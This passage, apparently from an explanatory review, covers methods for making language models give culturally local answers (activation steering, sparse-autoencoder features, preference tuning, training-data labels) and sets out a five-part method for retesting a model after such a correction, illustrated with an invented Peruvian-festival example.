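To find the layers where the country affects the answer, the researchers copied the internal state from one prompt into the processing of another, one layer at a time. In Gemma 2 9B, copying between about layers 23 and 30 increased local answers the most. They then tried several layers and strengths and kept the best combination for each country. They apparently chose it using the same questions as the final test, so the results may be slightly too high. The table gives the percentage of local answers.

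| Country | No country named | Steered | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 77.7 | 88.3 |
| France | 59.7 | 67.2 | 89.5 |
| Russia | 55.1 | 74.4 | 85.8 |
| Turkey | 56.0 | 70.1 | 91.3 |
| United States | 59.9 | 74.3 | 89.5 |

For France, steering achieved about a quarter of the gain that came from naming the country, and for Russia nearly two thirds. The steered texts were also less repetitive than those produced by naming the country. GPT-4o judged the steered texts less stereotypical in four of five languages and more faithful to the culture in four of five, but most of these differences were within the margins of error.

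Steering can make a model give an answer from the wrong country. Asked for a traditional dance, the model steered with the Turkish vector named the dabke, which it placed in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. With the Bangladeshi vector, it named Bharatanatyam, which comes from Tamil Nadu in India. Asked for a local dish, it named Ukrainian borscht with the Russian vector. These are single examples, but a test whose only wrong option is American can't detect such errors.

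Veselovsky and colleagues also averaged the vectors of all the countries except one and applied the average to that country. With five options, this raised the share of Turkish answers from 28.5 to 44.1 percent, compared with 52.6 percent for Turkey's own vector. A general vector could help a service that doesn't know where its users live, but the model would still have to infer the country from the language.

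In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) built their steering vectors from more specific parts. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something recognizable, such as one that responds to olives and olive oil and is active in text about Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey.

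The researchers ran 4,334 statements about 22 countries through each model and kept the features whose activity best indicated the country. They averaged these features over each country's statements to get a profile of that country. To steer a model towards Thailand, they subtracted the average profile of the other 21 countries from Thailand's, converted the result back into the model's internal activations and added it at every layer.

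They also used the profiles to measure which countries a model defaults to. When the prompt named no country, 33.1 percent of Gemma 2 9B's answers were closest to the United States profile and 26.9 percent to the United Kingdom's. They assigned every answer to one of the 22 countries, so even a story with no cultural content counted towards some country's share. The list includes England and Scotland as well as the United Kingdom, but no country in sub-Saharan Africa and only Mexico from Latin America.

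Khanuja and colleagues report that steering made the answers match the 22 profiles much more evenly. This is weak evidence that the writing improved, because they steered with the same features they used to measure the result.

The comparison with prompting is more useful. Two language models judged pairs of texts. In each pair, one text was produced by steering without naming the country, and the other by a prompt that named it. For Gemma 2 9B, the steered text won 48 percent of comparisons on faithfulness to the culture and lost 24 percent. On rarity, meaning how uncommon the cultural details were, it won 53 percent and lost 17 percent. Text produced with both methods won 55 percent on faithfulness and 59 percent on rarity against text produced by naming the country alone.

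Part of this advantage may come from how the researchers set the steering strength. For each country, they chose the lowest strength at which the steered texts got a higher cultural score than the prompted ones and the writing stayed fluent. If they used the same writing tasks for the final comparison, this way of choosing the strength favoured steering. The judges' ideas of what is rare are also a poor guide to what a model knows, since an invented dish would seem rare too.

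The benefit of steering varied by country. Out of 25 faithfulness comparisons per country, steering won 19 and lost 3 for Thailand, but won 5 and lost 11 for Egypt. When the prompt also named Egypt, steering won 13 and lost 5. The steering vector alone may not have been specific enough to identify Egypt.

Steering did worse than naming the country in the multiple-choice test and better in the writing test. The two results are compatible, because steering may be strong enough to enrich a story but too weak to make the model choose the right one of two answers. Neither study asked people from the countries to judge the texts.

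### Changing the training data

*CARE* (2025) tested preference tuning, a kind of post-training in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 675 pairs in Chinese or 547 in Arabic. Pairs about foreign cultures alone lowered the model's scores on the native culture. Pairs about the native culture raised them from 4.69 to 4.87 for Chinese culture and from 2.98 to 3.50 for Arab culture, on a ten-point scale. A mixture of native and foreign pairs did better still, so developers can keep foreign data when they add local data.

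More pretraining had a larger effect. Models with extra pretraining in one language gained one to three points, and preference tuning added only another 0.2 to 0.4. That makes sense if preference tuning mainly changes which answers a model ranks higher, while pretraining exposes it to more facts. Pretraining also requires a large body of text in the language and much more computing.

Sahu and colleagues labelled the training data instead of adding to it. They added labels for the country, topic and type of cultural content to the training prompts and to the start of the answers. They randomly left many labels off the prompts so that the model would learn to infer them. Compared with training on the same data without labels, this raised the score on NormAd, a test of which behaviour is acceptable in a given country, by 8.0 points but lowered the BLEnD score by 1.0 point. The model seems to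 have become better at using context without learning more about food or holidays.

Specialized training can damage a model's other abilities. When Sahu and colleagues trained a finished model on only the cultural part of their data, its mathematics score fell from 60.1 to 55.1 percent. *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025), which trained a model on images and text, avoided this kind of forgetting by mixing in general examples. The model's largest gains still came in well-represented areas of culture, and highly localized traditions remained difficult for it.

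An unchanged average can hide losses for some countries. In *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), training on Arabic proverbs and poetry did not change overall accuracy on cultural questions, but it raised accuracy for some countries and lowered it for others.

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Cartography*, built a tool for collecting cultural knowledge from local people. It produced facts that GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 lacked even with web search. Training Llama models on this material improved their accuracy on related tests by 19.2 percent in the best of several cases. This is more direct evidence than the labelling experiment that new data can improve performance on questions about a culture.

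### Retesting after a correction

A better default is not evidence that a model has learned anything new. In this invented example, a developer tries two corrections to improve a model's answers for Peruvian users:

| Test | Original model | Correction A | Correction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peruvian festivals in a list of ten, no country named | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Correct answers on well-known Peruvian festivals, country named (%) | 85 | 85 | 86 |
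| Correct answers on little-known Peruvian festivals, country named (%) | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Correct answers on little-known Bolivian festivals, country named (%) | 30 | 30 | 22 |

Correction A makes the model offer Peruvian festivals more often but doesn't help it answer more questions about them. Correction B improves the model's answers about little-known Peruvian festivals, but it doesn't change which festivals the model offers by default, and it makes answers about Bolivian festivals worse. A developer who looked only at the lists would choose A and might wrongly claim that the model now knows more about Peru.

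Even B's improvement might not come from new knowledge. Models can store facts that they fail to recall, so the developer should give the original model the same questions with reasoning switched on. If it answers them correctly, the correction probably improved recall.

A full retest has five parts.

1. *Use new items.* The test should contain no festival, song or dish that the developer used for training, for choosing prompts or for setting the strength of steering. Otherwise the model may have memorized the answers, or the settings may suit only those items.

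2. *Ask with and without the country.* Give both the original and the corrected model the same questions in the local language, with the country as the only difference between the two versions. Repeat the test in English. A gain only when the country is missing points to a better default. With retrieval, also check whether the passages contain the answer, because a passage about the country in general can work as a hint.

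3. *Report little-known items separately.* Famous festivals can hide a lack of progress on the rest. The developer needs enough little-known items to measure a change, since with only 50 questions a rise from 30 to 40 percent could easily be chance.

4. *Check other countries and other abilities.* Include neighbouring countries, countries with the same language and some that played no part in the correction. Arif and colleagues kept eight countries on four continents, including Argentina, Ethiopia and Japan, out of both training and the choice of the final model. A mathematics test will show whether the correction damaged something unrelated.

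5. *Have local people judge the writing.* Residents of different ages and regions should read answers from both models without knowing which is which. They should mark errors, clichés and missing details separately, because a text can be accurate and still read like a tourist brochure.

Language models are a poor substitute for these readers. When Tan and colleagues had eight models judge the same GPT-4o answers, the share rated unbiased ranged from 10 to 99 percent depending on the model. Models are also weak at recognizing stereotypes specific to one culture. In *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026), training on Dutch instructions raised Qwen's score for detecting Dutch stereotypes only from 0.208 to 0.310.
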